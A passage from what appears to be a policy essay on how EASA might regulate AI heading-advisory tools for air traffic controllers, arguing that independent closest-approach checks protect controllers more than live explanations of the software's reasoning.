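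However, this argument mainly supports giving explanations to developers and auditors. No trial has yet shown that explaining a system's reasons during live work helps controllers reject bad advice, and experiments with medical students suggest that it can make bad advice more persuasive. A regulator could instead require a low error rate in specified traffic and an independent calculation of the closest approach for every advised heading. The software would withhold any heading that failed this check and show the controller the calculated closest approach for the others.

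EASA already accepts similar reasoning for AI tools that approved organisations use in their work. Its September paper suggests that such tools may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. The controller shouldn't be treated as the verifier for live advisories, because a busy controller can't fully verify each one. An automatic calculation could verify them, but only for what it covers. It would miss a turn that causes trouble in the next sector, and it would need to allow for wind and for pilots who respond slowly.

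Regulators therefore have good reason to require both model tests and proven performance, but less reason to insist that controllers receive the software's reasons during live work. EASA's objectives leave some room to omit those reasons, since the applicant has to establish how much explanation each output needs. The definition of explainability is more of an obstacle. The message "Nearest aircraft on new heading: D, 3 miles" would protect a controller more than a faithful account of how the program tends to behave, but it describes the traffic, not how the software produced its result. On a strict reading of the definition, an applicant who displayed only that message would not have explained the advisory.
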